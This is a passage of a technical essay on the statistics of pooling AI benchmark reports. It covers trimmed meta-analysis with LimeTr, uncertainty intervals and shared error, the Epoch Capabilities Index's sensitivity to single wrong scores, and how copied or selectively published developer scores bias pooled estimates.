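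The interval can also be unreliable when the mean is stable. *Efficacy of Immunoglobulin Therapy for Secondary Prevention of Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection* pools six studies and reports a relative risk of 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.00. Leaving out the two most influential studies changed the estimate only to 0.75, but it narrowed the interval to 0.71 to 0.80, about a fifth of its former width, and reduced the estimated between-study variance to zero. The paper keeps all six studies in its main analysis because no rule set in advance justified the exclusion.

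### Why trimming understates the spread

Trimming removes the most extreme reports, so the remaining ones agree more closely than the full set, even if every report was sound. Zheng, Afshin and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers estimated heterogeneity "by definition". They don't quantify the effect, but it can be calculated for normally distributed data.

Suppose that a large set of clean reports has equal standard errors, and the fit trims a share α. It keeps the reports within c standard deviations of the mean, where c is the point that leaves α/2 of a normal distribution in each tail. The kept reports have a variance equal to the original variance multiplied by

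k = 1 − 2cφ(c) / (1 − α),

where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. For 10% trimming, c is 1.645 and φ(c) is 0.103, so k is 0.62 and the standard deviation falls to √0.62, or 79% of its true value. For 20% trimming, c is 1.282 and φ(c) is 0.175, which gives a k of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 66%.

Trimming lowers the estimate of τ even more, because the model subtracts the full known error variance s² from a total that trimming has already reduced. The table shows the effect when τ and s are both 2.9 points. Its last column gives the true standard error of the pooled score relative to that of an untrimmed mean of the same clean reports.

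| Share trimmed | Standard deviation kept | Estimated τ (true value 2.9) | Standard error relative to no trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.4 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 66% | 0 | 1.69 |

The estimated τ falls to zero when the true τ is below about 0.8 times s with 10% trimming, or about 1.1 times s with 20% trimming. At 20%, the estimate can therefore miss real differences between sound evaluators that are as large as chance error. An estimated τ of zero after trimming is poor evidence that the remaining reports agree.

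The last column comes from the large-sample variance of least trimmed squares, which is 1 / (1 − α − 2cφ(c)) times that of the ordinary mean. Trimming clean, symmetric data doesn't bias the estimate but makes it less precise, because small changes in the data change which reports stay in the fit. When data are plentiful, the standard error is small anyway, which may be why earlier work found no loss of quality. The loss of precision is probably smaller with only ten reports, because there are few possible subsets to fit.

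LimeTr's estimate of 4.86 for a true between-study spread of 6 fits this pattern. LimeTr trimmed 6% of the good observations, which gives a k of 0.73. The total variance of a good observation was 6² + 4² = 52, so the formula predicts a τ of √(0.73 × 52 − 16), or 4.7. The close match is partly luck. The formula assumes that each observation has its own deviation, whereas the ten observations in each simulated study share one. Even without trimming, maximum likelihood would give an average of roughly 5.5 with only ten studies, so perhaps half of the shortfall comes from the small number of studies.

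The second LimeTr simulation is a cleaner test because the program also had to estimate the measurement error, from about 80 observations. Its estimate was 3.61, and the true value was 4. If trimming had depended on measurement error alone, the formula would predict an estimate of 3.4.

### Correcting the spread

The obvious correction is to divide the variance of the kept reports by k before subtracting s². But k depends on how many good reports the fit discarded, which the analyst doesn't know. Correcting LimeTr's 4.86 with the k for 6% trimming gives 6.2, close to the true value. Using the k for the full 20% gives 8.6, because that k is correct only if all 20 discarded reports were good.

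The analyst can therefore report two values of τ. The uncorrected value is appropriate if every discarded report was bad, and the fully corrected value if every discarded report was good. In the ten-report example, the kept scores have a variance of 3.5, and the full correction divides this by 0.44 to give 8.0. Both variances are below the chance variance of 8.4, so both values of τ are zero.

Zheng, Afshin and colleagues use a different adjustment, designed for small numbers of studies. They replace the estimated heterogeneity with an upper 95% limit calculated from the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine a parameter. For the eight kept reports, a rough version of this calculation gives a limit of 1.645 × √(2/8) × 8.4 = 6.9 for τ², or 2.6 points for τ. This is a sensible precaution when the estimate is zero. But the limit moves closer to the trimmed estimate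 as reports accumulate, while the bias from trimming stays the same size, so the adjustment would correct very little of that bias in a large analysis.

### Bootstrap intervals that repeat the trimming

A bootstrap measures uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many artificial data sets and recording how much the result varies. For a trimmed estimate, the measured uncertainty depends heavily on whether each repetition includes the trimming.

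In the simplest version, the analyst trims once, draws new sets of eight from the eight kept reports, and averages each set. In the example this gives 78.0 ± 1.3. This method treats the eight as if no other reports had existed. A conventional meta-analysis of already trimmed data has the same weakness. *Exposure-response relationship between transportation noise and cardiovascular disease outcomes* includes such an analysis, mainly to allow a direct comparison with its Burden of Proof results.

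The alternative is to draw ten reports with replacement from all ten and trim two from each draw. About 32% of draws contain three or more 60s, so at least one survives the trimming and lowers the pooled score by about two points. About 12% contain four or more, and the score falls to about 73.5 or lower. The lower end of the 95% interval is therefore below 73.5, compared with 76.7 when the trimming is not repeated.

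If the only evidence against the two scores in the 60s is their distance from the others, the wider interval is right, because another ten evaluators could easily include three with the same fault. If the logs show that the provider cut off answers, the analyst should discard those two reports before the fit and treat the other eight as the full data set.

LimeTr's built-in method falls between these two. Zheng and colleagues simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted model and refit each one, trimming included, so the interval allows for the precision lost by choosing among good reports. But the simulated data come from the trimmed estimates, in this example a mean of 78.0 and a τ of zero, so they contain no faulty reports and too little spread. The interval can't account for the chance that there are more bad reports than the trimming quota. Zheng and colleagues leave the procedure's exact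 theoretical properties to further research.

### The average score and the next report

An interval for the average μ is different from an interval for what another evaluator would find. The dispute over the Burden of Proof studies centres on this distinction. For red meat and type 2 diabetes, Glenn and colleagues calculated a relative risk of 1.24 with a 95% interval from 1.12 to 1.36. They complained that the Burden of Proof interval was about 2.5 times as wide as a conventional one and included a relative risk of 1, meaning no effect. *Reply to* (Aravkin, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), by the method's developers, explains that the Burden of Proof interval is a prediction interval, which shows how much the result of one new, large, high-quality study might vary. A conventional interval keeps shrinking as studies accumulate, even if they contradict each other.

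Including between-study heterogeneity can make the interval much wider. For chewing tobacco and oesophageal cancer, Gil and colleagues give a relative risk of 2.14, with an interval from 1.77 to 2.57 when they leave out heterogeneity and from 0.89 to 5.15 when they include it.

The interval for μ suits a claim about the typical benchmark score, and the prediction interval suits a claim about the score a new evaluator's setup would produce. After trimming, the prediction interval applies only to sound evaluators. Two of the ten reports in the example were faulty, so there is a good chance that the next published score will be another one near 60.

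### Errors that every report shares

So far, all the intervals in the ten-report example are based on a chance error of 2.9 points for each report and on the assumption that these errors are independent. Zheng and colleagues also assume independence throughout their paper. The assumption fails for reports on the same benchmark because they share the part of their error that comes from the choice of questions.

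The model needs an extra term for this:

y_i = μ + b + u_i + e_i.

Here μ is the typical score on questions of this kind in general, b is the shared error from the choice of questions, and e_i is now only the variation between runs. With h reports kept, the variance of the pooled score is

σ_b² + (τ² + s_run²) / h.

Trimming can't reduce σ_b², because b moves every score by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. The analyst also can't estimate σ_b by giving all the reports a shared random effect. One benchmark supplies only one value of b, which isn't enough to estimate how much b would vary from one set of questions to another. The analyst therefore has to add σ_b² after the fit.

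If the eight kept reports share none of the 2.9-point error, pooling them gives a 95% half-width of 2.0 points. If they share all of it, the half-width is 5.8, the same as for a single report. The earlier rough split for GPQA-Diamond, 1.4 points from the answers and 2.6 from the questions, gives a half-width of 5.1, which an unlimited number of reports would lower by only 0.1.

Separating the two parts also changes the estimate of τ. The shared question error can't make reports differ from one another, so the standard deviation of the eight kept scores, 1.9 points, should be compared with the run-to-run error of 1.4. This gives a τ of 1.2. If each report is entered with its full standard error of 2.9, the fit sets τ to zero because the scores vary less than that error predicts. Entering the full standard error can therefore hide real differences between evaluators.

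The next table gives intervals around the same pooled score of 78.0, using this split and the uncorrected τ of 1.2.

| What the interval covers | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Typical score on these 198 questions | 1.3 |
| Typical score on similar questions in general | 5.2 |
| One new run by another sound evaluator on these 198 questions | 3.9 |

These figures assume the two 60s are known faults and use the normal multiplier of 1.96. With only eight reports, a t-distribution would be safer and would widen the 1.3 to about 1.7.

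The run-to-run part may be larger than the split suggests, especially for agents. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) finds that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts. It fits a model that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task and adds a parameter for the extra variation. On AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon, this parameter markedly improved the fit, and standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. When an evaluator has published repeated runs, the scatter of those runs therefore gives a better estimate of s_run than a formula does.

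The ranking of agents barely changed in Buran and Čadek's analysis, with a correlation of at least 0.995. Shared question error also affects comparisons less than absolute scores, because questions that are unusually easy for one model are often easy for others too. An analyst comparing two models on the same benchmark should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the difference directly, using question-level results if they exist. Adding the two 5.2-point intervals as if they were independent would usually overstate that uncertainty.

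## How far bad reports move an estimate pooled across benchmarks

Many pairs of model and benchmark have only one report, which can be compared only with scores for other models and other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores across both, and its formula is simple enough to show how far one wrong score moves a model's overall rating.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

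Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model m a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. With a steeper slope, scores rise by the same amount over a narrower range of capability.

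Ho and colleagues' data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible pairs and an average of 7.4 scores per model. The models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models got surprisingly high or low capability estimates.

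They estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared gaps between actual and predicted scores. A small penalty on large parameter values (regularization) stabilises the fit. The formula doesn't fix the scale, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

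The fit is fairly loose. The mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.0098, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points. A 10-point error in one report is therefore no larger than the typical prediction error. Part of the prediction error reflects real specialization, such as Claude models scoring higher on coding than predicted.

### How the index handles several scores for one pair

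The formula takes only one score for each pair of model and benchmark, so where a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the same rule for the current index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings such as thinking effort and inference provider to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. It combines models only if they have the same name and release date.

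Taking the highest reported score is nearly the same as aiming for the best-elicited score, and it has the same weakness. Once a better score exists, a low score from a provider that cuts off answers no longer counts, but a single inflated score can also replace any number of sound ones. If five settings are equally good and each score has a run-to-run error of 1.4 points, luck alone makes the highest about 1.6 points too high on average. Epoch AI reduces this bias in its own tests by repeating them, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond.

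Rescaling can enlarge an error before the fit begins. Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing scores zero and the highest score possible on a flawed benchmark becomes one. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems. Dividing by the remaining 57% turns a 5-point error in a report into 8.8 points. On a four-choice test, the correction for guessing turns a 3-point error into 4 points.

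The fitting method has changed since the 2025 paper. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page introduced a Bayesian version on 4 November 2026. It keeps the same sigmoid but, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, replaces the squared gaps with a beta distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The fit estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, and the assumed noise shrinks as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%.

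For small errors in the middle of the range, the new method behaves much like least squares. It is more sensitive to false scores at the ends of the scale, because they are far less likely under a beta distribution than under a normal one. For example, the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 had scored 100% on a task where a proper count gave 70.9%. Suppose such a score entered the index for a model with a predicted score of 71%, on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 (the centre of Epoch's prior). Epoch would first clip the score to 99.9%. The clipped score would then pull the estimate of the model's capability about four times as hard as it would under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The highest-score rule would also keep the false score in the data.

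### The shift from one wrong score

Ho and colleagues don't calculate the effect of a single wrong score, but it follows from their model. The calculation is easiest if the benchmark difficulties and slopes are held fixed and the regularization is ignored. The estimate of C_m then minimises

Σ (y_b − f_b(C_m))²,

where y_b is the published score on benchmark b and f_b is that benchmark's curve. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

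Σ g_b (y_b − f_b(C_m)) = 0, with g_b = α_b p_b (1 − p_b).

Here p_b is the predicted score and g_b is the slope of the curve at that point, or how many points of score one unit of capability is worth there. If the score on benchmark j is wrong by δ, the left side changes by g_j δ. A change ΔC in capability lowers it by about ΔC × Σ g_b². The two must cancel, so

ΔC ≈ g_j δ / Σ g_b².

With α = 1 and a score near 50%, g is 0.25. A 10-point error on one of four such benchmarks moves the model's pooled estimate by 0.25 × 0.1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 0.10 units. The table gives this and other cases with α = 1, and converts each shift into months at 0.55 units a year.

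| The model's scores | Error | Shift in capability | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 near 50% | 10 points on one | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 12 near 50% | 10 points on one | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 4 near 95% | 3 points on one | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| 1 near 50%, 3 near 95% | 10 points on the score near 50% | 0.36 | 7.9 |
| 1 near 50%, 3 near 95% | 3 points on one score near 95% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 4 or 12 near 50% | 10 points on all, in the same direction | 0.40 | 8.7 |

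A shift of 0.10 units can reorder leading models, because the top ten in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues relate capability to METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Under their conversion, a 0.10-unit increase multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.10), or 1.45.

The shift is less striking when compared with the index's own uncertainty. If ordinary misses have a standard deviation of 10 points, a capability estimate based on four mid-range scores has a standard error of 0.1 / √(4 × 0.0625), or 0.20 units, and one 10-point fault moves the estimate by half of that. Trends over many models are even less affected. Ho and colleagues refitted their data 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed, and the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55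 when all benchmarks were included.

The choice of α = 1 also makes the shifts look larger than they would be on many current benchmarks. By convention, 1 is WinoGrande's slope, and steeper benchmarks give more precise estimates of a model's ability. The current index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this scale since September 2024. One of the old units is therefore worth roughly 25 points, and a slope of 1 becomes about 0.04 per point. The *Methodology* page lists slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. With four benchmarks like WeirdML and scores near 50%, a 10-percentage-point error in one score moves a model by 1.25 index points, or 1.1 months of frontier progress. With four like ARC-AGI, it moves the model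 by 0.5 points, or 0.4 months.

Errors of this size carry over to work that uses the index to measure models. *Frontier Lag* finds that the median academic paper tests a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, and an error of 1.25 points hardly matters to a gap that large. Among the 746 papers that state their evaluation date and test a rated model, the median gap is 3.52 points, and the same error would be about a third of it. Such errors would not average out well over thousands of papers, because the papers share about 165 rated models.

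### Scores near the ceiling

A 3-point error near 95% moves the capability estimate more than a 10-point error near 50%, because the curve is almost flat near 95%. At 95%, g is only 0.0475, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point with Epoch's public code. Its simplified model estimates an AI model's capability to within 0.75 index points from a 50% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 alone, but only to within 4 points from a 95% score.

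The post assumes equal noise at every score, but warns that actual scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If the error is pure chance, the standard error of a score p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so the uncertainty in capability should be about 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, not the 5.3 times that equal noise implies. Errors from software faults have no reason to shrink in this way. A harness that misses a tenth of the correct answers lowers a score of 95% by almost 10 points.

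Large errors near the ceiling can only be downward, and the formula approximates their effect poorly. If four benchmarks have identical curves and scores of 95%, and one published score drops to 65%, the formula gives a shift of 1.6 units. The exact least-squares shift is 1.0 unit, because the curve steepens as the estimate falls. A single report therefore still moves the estimate by the equivalent of 22 months of progress.

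The case in the fourth row of the table is the more common danger. When a model has one mid-range score and three near 95%, the mid-range score supplies 90% of the information, as measured by its share of Σ g_b². Epoch's current entry rule partly addresses this by requiring at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. With slopes of 1 and exactly four scores in that range, the largest shift from a 10-point error is 0.32 units by the formula, compared with 0.40 for a model with a single informative score.

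### Errors that scores share

The shift in the last row of the table is the same for 4 and 12 benchmarks. If every score is 10 points too low, each extra benchmark has the same error, so pooling more of them doesn't reduce it. Using twelve benchmarks therefore doesn't protect an analyst from a shared error when all twelve scores come from one developer's technical report or from tests run through one faulty provider.

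The effect of a fault on the estimates depends on which scores share it. When a harness lowers every model's score on one benchmark by a similar amount, the fit raises that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the capability estimates hardly change. When a fault lowers all of one model's scores, the fit can only account for it by lowering that model's estimated capability. The worst mixed case is a benchmark on which half of the models ran under a generous scaffold and half under a plain one, because no single difficulty fits both groups.

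Developers can also bias an estimate by publishing only their good results, even if every number is correct. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this risk and describes two safeguards, Epoch's own tests and scores from independently run leaderboards. Of the 59 benchmarks in the current index, 13 are Epoch's own evaluations, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 rely on developers' reports. The developer-reported ones are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so older models are the most exposed to this bias. Ho and colleagues looked for it by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large.

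Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the current scale, an error in either model's scores stretches or compresses the whole index. If bad reports made GPT-5 look one point too capable, the estimated gap between the anchors would be 21 points, and rescaling it to 20 would put a model that should be at 170 at 168.1. That model's published interval describes its position relative to the anchors, so readers can't detect this kind of error from it.

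### A test with developer-reported scores

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence on how disagreement about setups affects a pooled ranking. Its dataset, WildScores, has 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Like Ho and colleagues, Lin and Lin fit one S-shaped curve for each benchmark and estimate one ability score for each model.

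They handle suspicious scores at two stages. Before the fit, they drop any pair whose sources differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That removes the sound report along with the faulty one, and it can't catch an error in a pair with only one source. During the fit, each score has a weight that depends on its standardized residual r, which is its gap from the curve divided by the standard deviation of the gaps on that benchmark:

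w = min(1, (3 / |r|)²), but never below 0.001.

Scores within three standard deviations get full weight. At four standard deviations the weight is 0.56, and at six it is 0.25. No score is dropped entirely, and the analyst doesn't choose how many to penalise.

This soft weight is vulnerable to masking, as ordinary outlier tests are, because Lin and Lin calculate the standard deviation from all the scores on the benchmark, including the bad ones. WildScores requires about 15 scores per benchmark. If 14 of them lie exactly on the curve and one is wildly wrong, the wrong one inflates the standard deviation so much that its own r is only about 4, and its weight can't fall much below 0.56, however wrong it is. If two of the 15 are wrong by the same amount, both have an r just under 3 and keep their full weight. The weight of a single extreme error can fall further on benchmarks with more scores,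 to about 0.24 at the average of 36 scores.

Lin and Lin don't test whether the weight detects deliberately added errors. On a separate dataset from Artificial Analysis, changing the weight's limits altered their accuracy measures by at most 0.007, which suggests that few scores there were extreme enough for the change to matter.

Their screen for inconsistent setups had a larger effect. It removes 38 benchmarks on which the reports may refer to different versions or settings, such as LiveCodeBench scores from different date windows or IFEval scores under different marking rules. To measure accuracy, they withhold whole families of related benchmarks, fit the abilities to the rest, and compare the resulting order of models with their order on each withheld benchmark. They measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

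The comparison uses the same models and the same 66 withheld benchmarks with and without the screen. With a small curated pool, which starts from ten well-known benchmarks, the screen raised the correlation from 0.743 to 0.791. With the full pool, it raised the correlation from 0.794 to 0.815. This matches the influence formula, in which each bad score moves the estimate more when there are fewer other scores. Lin and Lin caution that the screen changes which benchmarks are in the pool as well as how consistent the pool is. Only five of the ten curated benchmarks pass the screen, and those five may be better predictors of the withheld ones. Removing 38 benchmarks at random, many times over, would help separate the two explanations.

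Discarding too much data may also weaken predictions. Before the screen, the full pool with all its inconsistencies (0.794) predicted slightly better than the screened curated pool (0.791). In the main comparison, on 120 withheld benchmarks, expanding from the curated to the full pool raised the correlation by 0.036. Screening reduced this gain to 0.024, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

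#### Adding third-party measurements

In an appendix, Lin and Lin add scores for 13 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis measured with its own harness. Each source has a separate curve, so a constant difference between the harnesses isn't counted as disagreement. If every set of scores counts as a new benchmark, these 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight rises from 33.8% to 44.1%, only because two parties ran them. This moves models by an average of 5.6 places out of 354.

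Lin and Lin can limit this by giving less weight to scores with similar benchmark descriptions. When both sources of a benchmark share a description, the 13 benchmarks have 35.9% of the weight and the average move is 4.2 places. So most of the movement probably comes from what Artificial Analysis measured rather than from the extra weight. Accuracy on withheld benchmarks changed by less than 0.005 under either weighting, but the withheld scores come from developers, so the test can't show which source was closer to the truth.

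A stricter version matches 824 Artificial Analysis scores to a developer's score for the same model and benchmark. It splits the benchmark's weight equally among the available scores, which keeps the combined share at 33.66%. This is the better rule for repeated reports, because a second measurement should make a benchmark's score more reliable without increasing the benchmark's weight.

#### Selective reporting

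They also simulated selective reporting, using an almost complete table of scores from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They kept a quarter of the scores, chosen either at random or in a way that favoured high scores. When the selection favoured high scores, the correlation with withheld tasks was 0.11, down from 0.17 under random selection. The same 30 models were on average 5.0 places away from their full-data rank, up from 3.7. Every score in this experiment was genuine, so a trimmed fit had no spurious report to discard.

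### Setting up a trimmed version in LimeTr

None of these methods trims. A trimmed version can keep the structure of the capability model. In LimeTr, the natural starting point is the log-odds of each reported score, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), because the sigmoid then becomes a straight line:

z_i = α_b(C_m − D_b) + u_s + e_i.

Report i gives the score of model m on benchmark b from source s. The term u_s is a deviation shared by all of that source's reports, and e_i is everything else. The data should have one row per report, because keeping only the highest score for each model and benchmark discards the scores needed to compare sources.

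The slopes are hard to fit because they multiply capabilities that are also unknown. An analyst can take the slopes from an ordinary fit, hold them fixed while LimeTr estimates the capabilities and difficulties, then update them and repeat. Alternatively, the analyst can supply the whole expression, since the framework of Zheng and colleagues allows a nonlinear formula for the fitted values. The scale also needs an anchor, and the scores that define the anchor should be exempt from trimming. Otherwise the meaning of a unit could change with the trimming fraction.

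The error variances need more care here than for a single pair. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so the chance error in a score of 80% is only 0.3 points, and a typical 10-point miss by the capability model is about 30 standard errors. If the analyst enters chance error alone, the fit will use its trimming quota on large benchmarks, where ordinary specialization produces misses of many standard errors, and will keep faulty scores on small benchmarks. The variance of e_i therefore has to include the ordinary scatter around the curves. An analyst can let LimeTr estimate the variance of this scatter or add it to every s_i² after a first fit.

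#### Grouping by source

LimeTr also requires as input which reports share a deviation. Once copied scores are removed, the right group is all reports from tests run by one organisation using one harness.

Grouping by source can correct a fault only if the sources overlap. If a leaderboard operator tests many models on one benchmark, the fit can't separate the operator's deviation from the benchmark's difficulty, but this doesn't harm the ranking. A developer that tests only its own models is a bigger problem. If its harness adds 5 points to every score, the data look exactly as they would if its models were better. Because the fit penalizes a large u_s but not a higher C_m, it attributes the whole advantage to capability. Third parties that test many developers' models, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, can reveal such an offset, but only if they have tested some of the same pairs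 as the developer.

Even with good grouping, some faults will go undetected. For the earlier model with one score near 50% and three near 95%, the estimate rises by 0.36 units if the score near 50% is 10 points too high. After the refit, the faulty score is only about 1 point from its curve, while the three sound scores are each about 1.7 points away. The trimmed fit compares subsets and doesn't rely only on those residuals, but removing the faulty score would improve the fit by less than the usual scatter, so the procedure would probably trim other scores instead.

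### Models left with too few scores

LimeTr applies one trimming quota to the whole dataset, with no limit on how many of the removed scores belong to the same model. Trimming 10% of the 1,324 scores in the 2025 data would remove 132. If the removals were random, a model with exactly four scores, the minimum that Ho and colleagues set, would have a 34% chance of losing at least one and a 5% chance of losing two or more.

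The removals would not be random, and concentrating them on models with few scores can reduce the misfit more. Each model has its own free capability, so when only one of its scores remains, the capability can be adjusted to match that score perfectly. The score then adds nothing to the misfit, even if it is wrong. If a model has four scores, two implying a capability of 2.0 and two implying 2.6, discarding either pair makes the other fit perfectly. The output would then show a well-fitted model, with no sign that discarding the other pair would have worked about as well.

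Checking the fitted weights after every run will find these cases. The analyst can count the scores each model keeps and leave out any model with fewer than four informative ones. But this removes a model from the results because of the trimming, which is strange if only one of its reports was doubtful.

Another option is to limit the trimming within each model. LimeTr has no setting for this, but a program that uses concentration steps can add it. At each step, the program goes through the reports from worst fit to best and discards them until it fills the quota, skipping any whose removal would leave its model with fewer than four scores. For the current fit, this removes the largest total misfit that the limit allows, so the objective still never increases. Limiting the trimming within each benchmark as well would need a more elaborate search, because discarding the worst fits first no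 longer guarantees the best choice.

Because of the limit, trimming can't remove any scores from a model with exactly four, so it doesn't protect that model's estimate. The whole quota goes to models with more scores, where each report has less influence. On mid-range benchmarks, a 10-point error shifts the estimate by 0.03 units for a model with 12 scores and by 0.10 for a model with four, but trimming would protect only the model with 12.

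For models with few reported scores, calculating the influence of every report before any trimmed fit is more useful. This influence, g_j / Σ g_b², can be calculated from the ordinary fit alone, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the shift in the estimate from a 10-point error. Sorting the reports by influence shows which scores most need their source, harness and version checked by hand. A report near the top is worth checking even if it fits perfectly, because a score with enough influence pulls the curve's prediction to itself.

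## When the discarded reports are the informative ones

The vitamin A analysis by Zheng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell what a trimmed fit has removed. Its 12 trials supplied 14 data points, because two reported both illness and deaths from diarrhoeal disease. Each point is the natural logarithm of a relative risk, so a negative number means the supplements reduced the risk. Trimming 10% removed two trials, moved the mean effect from −0.15 to −0.05 and cut the between-trial variance almost to zero.

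All the trials that stayed in the fit concerned children aged one or younger, whereas one of the two discarded trials included children up to ten and the other covered ages three to six. One of the discarded trials also took place in slums. Zheng and colleagues call the pair potential outliers and the slum population non-representative, but they present the analysis to show how outliers can affect results and don't discuss its interpretation in detail.

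One reading is that the two trials are unreliable and vitamin A has at most a small effect. The other is that vitamin A protects older children much better than infants, and that the fit has discarded all the evidence for this. Both readings give the same estimate for infants. If the model had a separate mean for older children, the estimate for infants would still be about −0.05, because the two trials would no longer affect it. But under the second reading, this estimate applies only to infants and is wrong for children in general.

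There is some statistical support for the age explanation. If age had no effect on the result, there would be only a 1 in 66 chance that the two worst-fitting of the 12 trials were the two with older children. But nobody proposed age as the explanation in advance, and an analyst who looks through twenty characteristics, each shared by two of the trials, has about a one in four chance of finding such a match by luck. More trials in older children could settle the question, but changing the trimming fraction could not.

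### Four premises

The argument for discarding the worst-fitting reports rests on four premises:

1. Most of the reports measure the target quantity.
2. Those reports do not share an error.
3. A report that lies far from them is therefore faulty.
4. A faulty report says nothing about the target, so the analysis loses nothing without it.

If all four premises are true, a trimmed fit does roughly what a well-informed analyst would do by hand. The breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays near the majority of reports. The premises are needed to conclude that the majority is near the truth, and the scores alone can't confirm any of them.

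Even when reports share a model name, most of them may not measure the same quantity. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats the remark as an admission of manipulation. It is one person's account, given as he was leaving the company, and it does not include the size of the effect. If it is accurate, each published score may be correct for some model, though no single model achieved them all. Later tests of the released model would then disagree with the company's figures on several benchmarks, and copies of those figures could easily outnumber the tests.

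### Copied scores

Suppose a developer reports a score of 85 for its model and five other publications repeat it. Three evaluators run the benchmark themselves and get 75, 76 and 77. The table uses a standard error of 2.9 points for every score and treats all nine reports as independent, as an analyst would if they had not traced the copies.

| Reports in the analysis | Trimmed | Pooled score | 95% half-width |
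|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, of which six say 85 | None | 82.0 | 2.8 |
| Nine, of which six say 85 | Three | 85.0 | 2.3 |
| Four, with the copies removed | None | 78.25 | 3.9 |
| Four, with the copies removed | One | 76.0 | 3.3 |

With the copies in the data, trimming removes all three independent runs and raises the estimate by three points. Without the copies, it removes the developer's score and lowers the estimate by about two points. The two trimmed intervals, 82.7 to 87.3 and 72.7 to 79.3, don't overlap. Trimming narrows both intervals, so the analyst would be more confident in either estimate than before.

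Copied scores can survive trimming without being a majority, because they agree perfectly. If only three of the six reports listed 85 and the analyst trimmed half of the reports, the fit would still keep the 85s. Copied scores are probably common, since only eight of the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined re-ran the comparison models under one setup.

The developer's score could still be right after the copies are removed. Its 85 is nine points above the average of the three other runs, which is too large a gap to be chance if all four used the same questions and runs vary by about 1.4 points. But the developer may have used a better scaffold or a longer output limit. If the three evaluators who now form the majority all used the same plain harness, it may have held the model back in all three runs.

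### Scores that stay private

A majority of reports can also share a bias because developers publish only their good results. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry statistical model turns these votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and the academic labs tested none.

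Choosing the best of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can exploit noise by publishing the higher score and withholding the lower.

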